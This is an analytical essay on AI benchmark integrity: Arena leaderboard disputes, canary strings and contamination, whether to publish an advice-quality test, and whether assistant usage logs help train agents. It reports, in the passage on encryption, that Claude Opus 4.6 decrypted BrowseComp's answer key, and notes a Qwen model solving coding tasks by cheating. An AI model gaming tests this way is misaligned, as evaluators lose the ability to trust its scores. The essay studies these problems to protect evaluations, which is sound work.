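Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and may not reflect general progress. The table only partly supports this. Examples of good chat answers probably wouldn't teach a model more facts, so the flat MMLU scores don't show that the ArenaHard gains were specific to the Arena. The model may have become generally better at answering people's difficult questions. A test of open-ended questions from another source would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

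### What the Arena's operators replied

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts with a model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how people would vote. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with the site's own (98.6%).

Arena also disputed the figures on data access, saying that open models account for 40.9% of the site's activity, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

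The sharper dispute was over private testing. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site in the month before Meta released Llama 4. Developers could test many versions and publish only the score of the one they released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses a simulation to estimate the resulting gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation's assumptions were arbitrary and estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

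A rough calculation supports Arena. If 50 versions are equally good, the luckiest will on average score 2.25 standard deviations above its true level. With 3,000 votes, and evenly matched opponents, that comes to

$$2.25\times\frac{400/\ln 10}{\sqrt{3000\times 0.25}}\approx 14$$

points on the Arena's scale. New votes after the release gradually remove even this.

Luck is only part of the benefit, though. Cohere submitted two versions of another model that its own tests rated about equally, and they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The error margins overlap slightly, so some of the gap may be chance. Any real difference would remain after more votes, because it exists only if the site's visitors prefer one version. Arena considers this a good thing because the site helps developers find their best models. That is true if the visitors' preferences match what other users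 need. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a reason to doubt that they match, which is that the visitors tend to be developers and like puzzles such as counting the letter r in "strawberry".

Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the practice of quietly dropping low scores. In its longer reply, Arena promised to say explicitly that all developers may test several versions. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It did not accept the recommendation to publish every version's score.

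### Keeping a test out of training

Test designers have several defences, and each covers only some of the ways in.

| Defence | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Training on web pages that carry the marker | Copies without the marker; developers who don't look for it |
| Encrypted files | Automatic collection from the web | Anyone who has the key |
| Private test set | Contamination from the web | The test's funder; the company whose model is being tested |
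| Fresh questions | Memorised answers | Practice on similar or repeated questions |
| Zero data retention | Later use of questions sent through an API | A provider that breaks its promise |

A marker string, also called a canary string, is a long random code included in a test's files so that developers can discard any document that contains it. The best-known marker comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, and many later tests include the same string.

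Developers have not consistently kept marked documents out of their training data. People have got GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the BIG-bench marker, which suggests that their developers didn't discard every document containing it. Those documents may not have been tests, since the marker also appears in articles about testing. A Google employee has confirmed that the company doesn't filter Gemini's training data by marker and instead searches for the text of benchmark questions. This can catch a copied question with no marker, but only if the question is already on Google's list. Filtering by marker would also exclude a small new test that carries the marker but isn't on the list.

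Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.5 system card that some test documents remained in its training data despite its efforts to remove them. It asks people who write tests to add markers to them, and people who publish models' answers to those tests to mark the answers too. The request is sensible, but less persuasive because Opus 4.5 can recite the most famous marker.

A model that can't recite a marker may still have trained on it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on made-up records containing secrets to test when the models would reveal them. When the secret was part of the input, models could copy it but often failed to recall it once it was removed, even after many repetitions in training. Recall could become reliable when models had to predict the secret from the surrounding text. The study was about privacy, but the same problem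 affects anyone who checks whether a developer has filtered out a test by seeing if a model can recite its marker.

Markers also can't protect material that was public before the test existed. A marker in SWE-bench's own files wouldn't cover the bug reports, fixes and release notes already on GitHub. This is one reason OpenAI recommends having experts write tests privately and putting passwords on published files.

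A password or encryption keeps out programs that collect web pages, but testers need the key, so a determined reader can usually find it. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test whose answers OpenAI had encrypted, and decrypted the answer key, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. This was cheating rather than contamination, but if an agent posts the answers it finds, they could end up in the next model's training data.

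Using fresh questions doesn't fully keep test questions out of training data, because people keep asking some of the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or about 9% counting close matches. A developer with December's prompts therefore had a small advantage in January. That advantage shrinks over longer periods as the prompts change. For example, English fell from over 80% of the Arena's prompts to nearly 50% in less than two years.

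Zero data retention is the only one of these defences aimed at the test run itself, and it depends on the provider honouring it. A tester without it can at least avoid accounts that share data in exchange for free tokens. Testers can run open-weight models on their own computers, without sending the questions to a provider. Most leading models can't be tested this way because they run only on servers that their developers or cloud partners control.

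## Should an evaluation of judgement or decision quality be published or withheld?

Passwords, marker strings and private questions protect a test's scores. But someone who writes a test may also worry about helping developers build more capable agents, and the two concerns can lead to different decisions about what to publish.

Suppose a non-profit has written 500 decision problems to find out which assistants give good advice. In one of them, an insurer must decide whether to keep covering cargo bound for a port where a strike looks likely. Experts grade each answer on whether it identifies the relevant facts, states what is unknown and recommends a sensible action. Many of the problems have no outcome that could later prove the experts wrong, so the grading is the most valuable part of the test.

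### The case for publishing

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes, as OpenAI did when it audited SWE-bench Verified. A bad test of judgement is harder to spot than a bad test of code, because the experts it relies on may share a bias. For example, underwriters might mark down any advice to accept a risk, and a critic would need to read the problems and grading instructions to notice the bias.

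Publishing the test would also help small toolmakers. A team of three building a forecasting assistant can't afford to hire experts to write hundreds of problems. With a published test, the team could find out within days that its tool agrees with whatever the user already believes.

The most ambitious argument for publishing is that tests put pressure on the large developers. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "epistemic virtue evals", an open set of tests for qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery, with leaderboards that journalists can follow. One is a flip test, which gives a model two scenarios that are identical except for which company or political side holds each position, and checks whether the model's verdict changes. Another extracts every claim a careful reader could attribute to an answer, including ambiguous ones, and checks each against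 sources.

Forethought argues that "in AI, you get what you can measure", and that companies may otherwise optimise for engagement. The GPT-4o episode supports this, since users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the version that turned out to flatter them. If customers don't notice a model's flattery, a public score can give its developer a reason to fix it.

This is part of the wider case for deliberately speeding up AI that helps people reason. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make that case for Forethought and suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now. Finnveden, also writing for Forethought, likes benchmarks because they last. The next model may make a forecasting tool obsolete, but people may keep trying to beat a hard benchmark for years.

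*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more cautious and suggests that a few hundred people work in the field. It also recommends designing benchmarks, and notes that the market will probably supply forecasting tools for financial trading but has less reason to supply tools for ethics or other kinds of prediction. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* expresses the larger hope that AI advisers with sound judgement would recognise runaway AI progress as dangerous and advise against it. Developers might train such warnings out of their models, so an independent test of the advisers would be useful.

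Publishing only the scores would create much of this pressure, however. Journalists and customers can compare assistants without seeing the 500 problems. Finnveden also doubts that specialised tests will do much to sway the people who matter, who may go by their general impression of how smart a model is. Scrutiny and the needs of small toolmakers are therefore the better reasons to publish the problems themselves.

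### The case for withholding

Once developers train on a test, its scores may stop measuring what they used to. For example, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how long a task can take a human expert before a model fails at it half the time. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of a METR post, excluding the public tasks usually changes the estimate little, but it lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. The estimate falls because it no longer counts the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks. The model may have seen those tasks in training, or it may be good at AI research.

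Developers could also use a published grader as a reward in training. Suppose the non-profit releases four graded answers to each of its 500 problems. Each set of four makes six pairs, so a developer would get up to 3,000 comparisons showing which advice experts prefer, enough to begin training a reward model. The developer could then use that reward model on new problems. Removing the original 500 problems from the training data would not undo the reward model's influence.

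Training a model on expert grades may also produce answers that only look wise. If the graders reward advice that admits uncertainty, a model can learn to add a paragraph about uncertainty to every answer, whether or not it has identified what is uncertain. *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces part of a study by Loru and colleagues that compared six language models with experts at rating news outlets. The models often matched the experts' ratings but may have relied on associations between words instead of the experts' criteria. The study didn't train models on the ratings, but doing so would probably make the problem worse.

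Forethought suggests changing evaluation methods from time to time so that developers can't optimise for one fixed measure. That is easier if the designer keeps some methods private.

Finally, an agent can use good judgement to pursue its own plans. 80,000 Hours accepts that work on forecasting "might dangerously boost AI planning capabilities". A commenter on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems do best where they can train on lots of data or feedback, and that there is little of either for philosophy or long-term strategy. They ask whether models could reason well in such fields "without greatly increasing AI capabilities in general". If the solution is a model that learns more from less data, that model will become better at nearly everything.

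The post's main author replies that people could also collect more examples of good reasoning or build systems around the model, such as structured debates. A footnote suggests such systems carry less risk of directly improving the model. Publishing expert-graded advice is closer to collecting examples, so it is one of the riskier ways to pursue the same goal.

Among supporters of publication, 80,000 Hours argues that such projects add very little to the billions of dollars already going into AI, that people can choose safer applications such as fact-checking, and that better decisions may be worth some acceleration. The first argument can also count against publication, because a test too small to help agents may also be too small to help assistants.

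Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make agents plan well and weaker reasons to make assistants honest. Publishing a test of honesty might therefore change what they do, whereas publishing a test of planning would mostly add to work they are already doing. This is a good argument for publishing tests for sycophancy, but it is less convincing for the non-profit's test, because businesses would pay for an agent with good strategic judgement.

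### Why a private test can still improve models

Keeping a test valid is a separate aim from avoiding a contribution to AI capability. A model that memorises the 500 published answers makes the test useless, but its advice hardly improves. If a developer instead trains the model on similar problems, the test can still work, but it has helped make the model more capable.

Keeping the problems private prevents memorisation if nobody leaks them. It does less to prevent practice, because developers can often work out what to practise from a description of the test. *How to game the METR plot* shows how this could happen with METR's graph. METR published a short description of every task in HCAST, the collection of software tasks behind most of the graph's data. An earlier version of the graph relied on only 14 tasks of 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and most HCAST tasks of that length involve cybersecurity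 puzzles or machine-learning engineering. A developer could generate similar tasks or buy them from a company such as Mercor.

The post doesn't accuse developers of training these skills to improve their position on the graph, and says they probably have other reasons. But a description of the non-profit's test could be more informative, because fewer developers have worked out how to train a model to give good advice. For example, the statement "Experts penalise advice that ignores the cost of waiting" would suggest a training target to anyone who hadn't thought of it.

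Developers can also use the scores alone to steer training. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* mentions this use of benchmarks alongside choosing models. The non-profit could limit this use by allowing each developer one or two submissions a year and reporting a single rounded score.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) makes the strongest case against publishing even the scores. Its author, who contributed a task to METR, argues that METR's graph has encouraged investment in AI and given developers a pace to keep up with. Neither effect requires anyone to train on METR's tasks. Two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's work when they wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. The author compares the graph to Moore's law, a prediction about computer chips that Gordon Moore later called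 "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies invested to keep up with it.

One reader of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* objects that METR released the graph in March 2025, after many of the models on it had come out, and that progress comes from computing power and discoveries. The graph can't have caused progress that came before it. But computing power costs money, so the objection doesn't rule out an effect on later investment. The Sequoia post shows that investors used the graph to explain their views, but it doesn't show that the graph changed where they put their money.

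The essay makes an exception for tests that encourage a particular direction for AI development, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. A sycophancy test fits this exception because a developer who improves the score has probably made the model more honest. The non-profit's test only partly fits, since it rewards strategic skill as well as honesty. The non-profit could score the two separately, publish the honesty scores for every model, and share the strategy scores only with people who need them, such as government evaluators.

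### Ways to release a test

Evaluators can usually publish part of an evaluation and withhold the rest. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes four levels of privacy for METR's tasks, ranging from those that only METR has seen to those with a public solution. METR told its task writers to keep task details off the public web and to turn off chat history if they used ChatGPT. It also warned them against using other assistants, including Claude, unless they could be sure the developer wouldn't train on their data.

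Even so, Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that around 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of those tasks METR used in the graph. The table compares six options, with examples of practice at METR and other organisations.

| Option | Example | Does it keep the scores valid? | Does it limit the help to developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Mercor's original APEX-Agents tasks, with rubrics | Only until developers train on them | No |
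| Public practice set, private test | ARC Prize's grid puzzles | Yes, unless the private items leak | Partly, since developers can imitate the practice items |
| Rolling questions | ForecastBench | Yes, against memorised answers | Very little, since old questions make good practice |
| Access on request | FrontierMath, where Epoch AI needs OpenAI's permission to share the problems OpenAI owns | Depends on who gets access | Partly, but it may also exclude small toolmakers |
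| Licence terms against training | No clear case among these organisations | Only if developers comply | Only if developers comply |
| Results only | METR's fully private tasks | Yes, apart from leaks during testing | Partly, since scores still guide training |

ForecastBench can keep replacing its questions at little cost, but the non-profit would have to pay experts for each new batch. It could still replace a tenth of its problems every year and publish the retired ones, so that outsiders could inspect them without seeing the current test.

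A licence that bans training on the test mainly restricts people who obey it, because outsiders can seldom tell what a developer trained on. A small non-profit toolmaker might refrain from tuning its model on the problems while a large company did so in secret. The ban still gives an honest company's staff a clear reason to remove the test from its training data, and it takes almost no effort to add.

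Access on request can work if the non-profit sets the rules before it accepts any money. The FrontierMath dispute arose partly because contributors didn't know that the funder would receive their problems. Contributors to a test of advice would want to know whether the funder can see the expert grades as well as the problems.

### A worked decision

The non-profit can compare its main options by roughly estimating the dollar gains and losses of each. The figures below are illustrative, except for the rate used to estimate the replacement cost.

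METR used to offer $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete a task, in a programme that stopped taking submissions in November 2024. If each of the non-profit's problems takes two hours, replacing the test would cost

$$500\times2\times\$300=\$300{,}000.$$

That is $600 a problem, well within the range that developers pay for training tasks.

Assume that a full release of the test would be worth $20,000 to each of 20 small toolmakers, or $400,000 in total. A split release would publish 100 practice problems and keep 400 in a private test that toolmakers could apply to take. Suppose this is three-quarters as useful to them, or worth $300,000. Publishing only the results would help them choose a model but not improve their own tools, and is worth $100,000 after costs.

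The split also has a running cost. If experts spent 15 minutes on each of 400 answers, at $150 an hour, grading one tool would cost $15,000. Grading all 20 would cost $300,000, as much as writing the test. The non-profit would therefore need a model to do most of the grading, with experts checking a sample. At $2,500 a tool, that would cost $50,000 for all 20 and reduce the value of the split to $250,000.

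The effect of training also depends on $p$, the chance that a developer trains on whatever the non-profit publishes, and $N$, the net value if the developer trains on all 500 problems. $N$ is the benefit of better advice from assistants minus the harm from more capable agents. Forethought recommends this comparison for tools with spillover effects. Someone who thinks good judgement makes agents safer would also count the added safety as a benefit.

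Assume that training on the 100 practice problems has 40% of the full effect, because a developer can write more problems like them. If $C$ is the replacement cost, the three options are worth

$$\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{full}}&=\$400{,}000-pC+pN\\
V_{\text{split}}&=\$250{,}000+0.4\,pN\\
V_{\text{results}}&=\$100{,}000.
\end{aligned}$$

All three options include published scores, so any effect of the scores themselves cancels out. The calculation also assumes that the private problems don't leak.

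With $p=50\%$ and $C=\$300{,}000$, full release is best if $N$ is positive, the split is best if $N$ is between zero and −$750,000, and publishing only results is best if $N$ is below −$750,000. The table shows how these limits move when one assumption changes.

| Change to the assumptions | Release everything if $N$ is above | Publish only results if $N$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | −$750,000 |
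| Replacement costs $100,000 | −$333,000 | −$750,000 |
| Replacement costs $900,000 | $1,000,000 | −$750,000 |
| 10% chance of training | −$2,000,000 | −$3,750,000 |
| 90% chance of training | $222,000 | −$417,000 |
| Toolmakers benefit twice as much | −$333,000 | −$1,750,000 |

The replacement cost affects whether the non-profit should release everything or use a split. It doesn't affect whether to withhold all the problems, because in this calculation neither the split nor publishing only the results damages the private test. The non-profit should withhold all the problems only if it expects training on them to do substantially more harm through agents than good through assistants. The more likely such training is, the less net harm is needed to justify withholding them.

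$N$ is very uncertain, but it is limited if a developer could buy similar problems for $300,000. Publishing these would then mostly save the developer that money. It might spend the savings on something else, but it wouldn't gain an ability it couldn't have bought. Publication could have a much larger effect if the experts had found a reliable way to recognise good strategic advice, because developers lack graders for this kind of work. The non-profit should therefore be more careful with the grading instructions than with the story about the insurer and the port.

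The split also lets the non-profit publish the remaining 400 problems later, whereas it couldn't withdraw them once developers had copies. It could start by publishing 100 problems and the grading instructions for honesty and calibration, while keeping the instructions for strategic skill private. Independent reviewers could inspect the private material under a confidentiality agreement, which would provide some of the scrutiny of full publication. The non-profit would lose little by releasing the rest once developers have better graders of their own or most models score near the top.

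## How much does data from an assistant help autonomous agents?

The log of the port forecast would be poor training data for an autonomous agent. The analyst decided what to ask, noticed the missing ballot and judged when the answer was good enough to use, so the log shows the model doing only the work in between. An agent has to do all of this itself, often over hundreds of steps. Records from some other assistants look much more like an agent's work.

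| Record | Steps and tool use | Signs of error and recovery | Result a developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Few or none | Complaints and rephrased requests | Rarely |
| Coding session | Often dozens of tool calls | Failed tests, corrections, interruptions | Whether tests pass and the programmer keeps the code |
| Research trail | Searches and pages read | Abandoned searches, rejected sources | Sometimes, for short factual answers |
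| Resolved forecast | Few, unless the tool searched for evidence | The user's revised probability | Yes, after the event |
| Strategic advice | Few | The expert's edits | Seldom |

Of the data that assistants produce, coding sessions most closely resemble the work of autonomous agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had chosen to log them publicly. The average session has about 13 user prompts and 110 tool calls. In 41% of sessions, the coding tool wrote virtually all the code that the programmer saved to the project, so many of these "assistants" were already working as agents. Users corrected the tool, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns, and 59% of the code it wrote survived. An AI developer could therefore use these records to learn where the model went wrong, how it recovered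 and which work was worth keeping.

Most of these exchanges are still short by an agent's standards, and only one in a thousand lasts longer than about an hour. Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as users hand over longer jobs and judge the finished result. If that happens, coding logs will become better training data for agents without any change in what is collected.

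### Why a developer can't simply replay the log

A usage log contains one attempt at each request, usually by an older model, whereas many RL methods compare several attempts by the current model. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026), a Meta-led study, gives this as one reason developers still need simulated environments even when they have product data. A developer can train a model to predict the log's text, but to use RL, the developer has to recreate the situation so that the new model can attempt the request itself.

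Recorded assistant sessions often can't be turned into tasks with checkable results. *SWE-Together* (2026) builds 109 such tasks from coding sessions, but warns that raw sessions may lack a clear goal, an observable outcome or a copy of the project that others can reproduce. Explicit ratings don't make up for this, because few people give them. Users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, rated only about 5% of interactions, according to *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025).

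A developer can also use the logs to simulate users. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes how researchers learned user profiles from SWE-chat and had another model, Kimi K2.6, play those users in new conversations. The model in training writes only the last reply in each conversation. This gives it practice in responding to people, which is useful for an assistant but covers little of what an agent does when it works unattended.

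### Evidence that training carries over

The most direct evidence comes from OpenHands. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that predicts whether an attempt succeeded, on about 152,000 pieces of work from real users' sessions. They knew what share of the code survived for only 4% of these pieces. For the rest, they used OpenAI's o3 to check for 24 features, such as too little testing or a frustrated user, and trained the critic to predict these as well.

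They then used the critic on SWE-bench, where a coding agent works alone. On tasks where the choice could affect the result, using the critic to pick the best of eight attempts gave a success rate 15.9 percentage points higher than picking at random. Critics trained only on benchmark attempts predicted real users' outcomes no better than chance, and some made the choices on SWE-bench worse. Records of people working with an assistant therefore helped improve an autonomous agent's results.

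The critic chose among the agent's attempts without improving the agent itself, though a developer could use the critic as a reward in training. Some of the benefit may have come from o3's labels. The sessions and the test both involved coding, so the result doesn't show that a forecasting tool's records would help an agent run a business. The Qwen team's gains from user feedback in *The Verification Horizon* don't show this either, because they were all on tests of coding agents.

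There is even less evidence that ordinary chat data helps autonomous agents. The experiments on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly tested how well models answered questions, so their small gains are weak evidence about performance on long tasks.

More studies have trained a model on one kind of professional work and tested it on another. They used purpose-built tasks, so they are better evidence about spillover from evaluations than from usage logs. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), Surge AI built a simulated computer-parts shop with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders and products. It trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks with expert-written rubrics. The model's success rate on 150 unseen tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

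The trained model also improved on tests that Surge AI hadn't built. On τ²-Bench Retail, another customer-service test, its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Toolathlon, where the tasks range from marking students' assignments to managing servers, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, or about seven more of the 108 tasks. The number it solved in all three runs went from 10 to 19. It also took 33 turns per task instead of 28. Surge AI sells this kind of training data and tested only one model, but knowledge of computer parts can't easily explain the Toolathlon result.

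Other results are much less encouraging. *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary RL on 400 examples of tool use raised average scores in unfamiliar domains by only about one point. A method that also changed the environment as the model learned raised them two to four times as much, but each condition was run only once.

Liu, Guan and colleagues found that training in one domain could even reduce performance in another. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on an online-shopping simulator, its success rate on household tasks in a text-based world fell from 25.8% to 10.8%. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples that included the household tasks, the rate fell less, from 21.9% to 17.0%. A developer of general models trains on many domains together, so it would probably avoid the largest losses, but it can't assume that data from one more profession will help in every domain.

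The results may differ because GLM 4.6 has 357 billion parameters and Llama has eight billion. The variety of tasks may matter too. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism of their simulated shop, but they didn't compare it with a less realistic one. Liu, Guan and colleagues compared four environments and found that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other skills better than training on the realistic household simulator. They think the amount of information the model has to sort through and how far ahead it has to plan matter more than realism, but they call their evidence indicative because they tested so few environments. If they are right, a log of short, tidy questions would help agents little, however realistic it is.

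### What Grok 4.5 can show

Grok 4.5 is the largest known case of a general model trained on assistant data, and it performs well on agents' tasks. Axios reported at the launch that SpaceXAI's own chart put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. A model trained on trillions of tokens of coding sessions can therefore also do well at long tasks, but these results don't show how much of that ability came from the sessions.

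Too much else changed to tell how much the assistant data helped. The companies started from a new base model, which Cursor places in a different size class from Composer 2.5, and trained it on a broader mix of data. They then used RL on hundreds of thousands of software and technical tasks, according to The New Indian Express' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*.

Neither company appears to have published a comparison that isolates the effect of the Cursor data, though they could have made one fairly easily. According to Cursor's forum announcement, the companies first pretrained the base model and then continued training it on the Cursor data. They could have copied the model between those two steps, trained the copy on the same amount of public code instead, and given both versions the same RL. The difference in their scores on long tasks would have measured how much the data from Cursor's users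 helped.

Later versions don't reveal how much the logs contributed either, because the companies kept changing several things at once. Cursor says Grok 4.7 has a larger base model and had a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. This weighting suggests the companies see RL on hard tasks as an important source of long-task ability, but the logs could still have contributed a lot.

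The companies' decision to train on so many tokens is weak evidence that the tokens help. Training on trillions of tokens is expensive, and the companies probably tried the data on smaller models first. But Cursor already had the data, and its rivals couldn't easily get the same data.

### How much one tool adds

Suppose the forecasting tool becomes popular and handles 10,000 queries a day, at 5,000 tokens each. In a year it would produce

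$$10{,}000\times5{,}000\times365\approx18\text{ billion tokens}.$$

If Cursor's "trillions" means three trillion, the tool's logs would equal 0.6% of that. Cursor collects billions of tokens for each five-hour update of Composer, so in about two days it would collect as much as the tool does in a year.

The tool's logs would make up a larger share of a later stage of training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a first stage of about 500 billion tokens of coding and reasoning data for ROME, a model designed for agents. The tool's 18 billion tokens would be 3.7% of that, and 18% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining. A developer probably wouldn't devote a fifth of midtraining to port forecasts, but there are enough logs to make a difference if their quality is high enough.

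Most of the tokens in each query come from news articles, which the developer can get elsewhere, and from the model's own answer. If users type 100 of the 5,000 tokens in each query, they contribute 365 million tokens a year, or about 0.01% of three trillion.

Token counts can also understate the data's value, because a few records may be far more useful than the rest. Suppose one query in a thousand ends with an expert correction that a developer could turn into a task. The tool would supply 3,650 of these corrections a year, though someone would still have to write the graders for the tasks. Mehta and colleagues improved a very large model with 1,000 tasks.

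*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent Cloud that learns from programmers' corrections. The researchers consider the raw logs too noisy to train on efficiently. Instead, when a programmer ignores or changes a suggestion, the system waits until they have finished with that spot and treats the code they left there as the right answer. A second model trims that code to the length of a single suggestion. After the completion model was trained on these corrections, programmers accepted 35.7% of its suggestions, up from 25.7%. The gain carried over to users outside the company. The test covered only code completion, so it shows that corrections can improve an assistant but not whether they would help an agent.

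Outcomes are similarly scarce. Wang and colleagues trained their critic with survival labels for only 4,266 pieces of work. For the forecasting tool, a resolved question with the analyst's reasoning could be more useful than thousands of unresolved ones.

### Would developers get the same data anyway?

A toolmaker could reply that a large developer doesn't need its data. OpenAI and Anthropic already train on sessions from their own chatbots and coding tools. Anyone can download SWE-chat, and about 69% of its data comes from Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic could collect much more from its own users. A developer can also buy 1,000 professional tasks for $200,000 to $2 million at the usual prices, which is little compared with what it spends on computing.

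Developers can also improve agents a lot without new user data. The Qwen team took coding tasks from public GitHub projects, filtered out the badly specified ones and monitored its model for cheating. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while the share it solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%.

For a tool whose users ask common questions, this reply is convincing. If its data disappeared, the developer would hardly notice.

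There are two good answers to it, and the first is that many small contributions add up. About 160 tools of this size would together produce three trillion tokens a year and cover far more professions than a coding tool does. But each toolmaker controls only its own share, so this argument applies better to people who can influence many tools at once. For example, a foundation that funds fifty forecasting and research tools could make data protection a condition of every grant.

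Second, some data has no ready substitute. A developer can't easily buy records of how experienced officials weigh a policy or how negotiators decide when to concede, along with the results of those decisions. The people are hard to hire, the cases are confidential, and the outcomes may take years to emerge or never become public. A tool that professionals use for such decisions might collect thousands of examples as a by-product.

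Tools for human judgement are the most likely to collect scarce data, which is awkward for people who want to build them. Data from a coding assistant is easier to replace than data from a strategic adviser, so the coding assistant's maker has much less reason to worry about helping autonomous agents. But scarce data is useful to agents only if what they learn from it carries over to other work, and no study described here has tested that for strategic advice.

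### What a toolmaker can do

A toolmaker that is worried about spillover has several options, and none of them closes every route.

| Option | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decline data-sharing programmes | Up to $1,416 a month in free tokens | The developer still receives every prompt, and customers must trust its promise |
| Get zero data retention | An approval process, and care to avoid features that store data | Customers can't check it, and it doesn't cover the toolmaker's own logs |
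| Run an open-weight model on its own servers | Hardware, engineers and perhaps weaker answers | The toolmaker's own logs |
| Limit logging | Bugs, misuse and poor forecasts become harder to spot | The developer's copy |
| Bind any future owner | A lower sale price and more reluctant investors | A new owner can change the terms for new data, and breaches are hard to detect |

Declining to share is the obvious first step, because a toolmaker that takes the free tokens has given the developer permission to train.

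Open-weight models give the strongest protection against the model's developer, which never receives the prompts. If the toolmaker rents the model from a hosting company, that company receives them instead. Open-weight models can also perform well. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi's open weights, ranked third on an index of coding agents. But Cursor did a great deal of extra training that a team of three couldn't afford. A small forecasting tool would have an easier time, since researchers have already published a specialised forecasting model with eight billion parameters. For a tool with ordinary data, spillover alone probably doesn't justify the cost of self-hosting, but customers' need for confidentiality may.

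Limiting logs is a harder trade-off, because the records most valuable for training an agent are also the ones the toolmaker needs. The toolmaker can't tell whether its forecasts are well calibrated unless it keeps them and their outcomes. It could keep only the probability, date and result for each question, and delete the text after 30 days. It should also let users correct forecasts on screen, so that the corrections don't go to the model's developer.

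A sale can undo all of this. After SpaceX bought Cursor, IDC (2026), a market research firm, warned that the answers Cursor receives from OpenAI's models could become training data for Grok, though it noted that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing them. A toolmaker can promise customers that no buyer may train general models on their past sessions, and give them the right to enforce the promise. But customers would struggle to discover a breach, and a bankruptcy court might not uphold the restriction. Deleting old sessions before the sale is safer, because the buyer can't train on records it never receives. The toolmaker should commit to this deletion in its customer contracts before a buyer who wants the data makes an offer.
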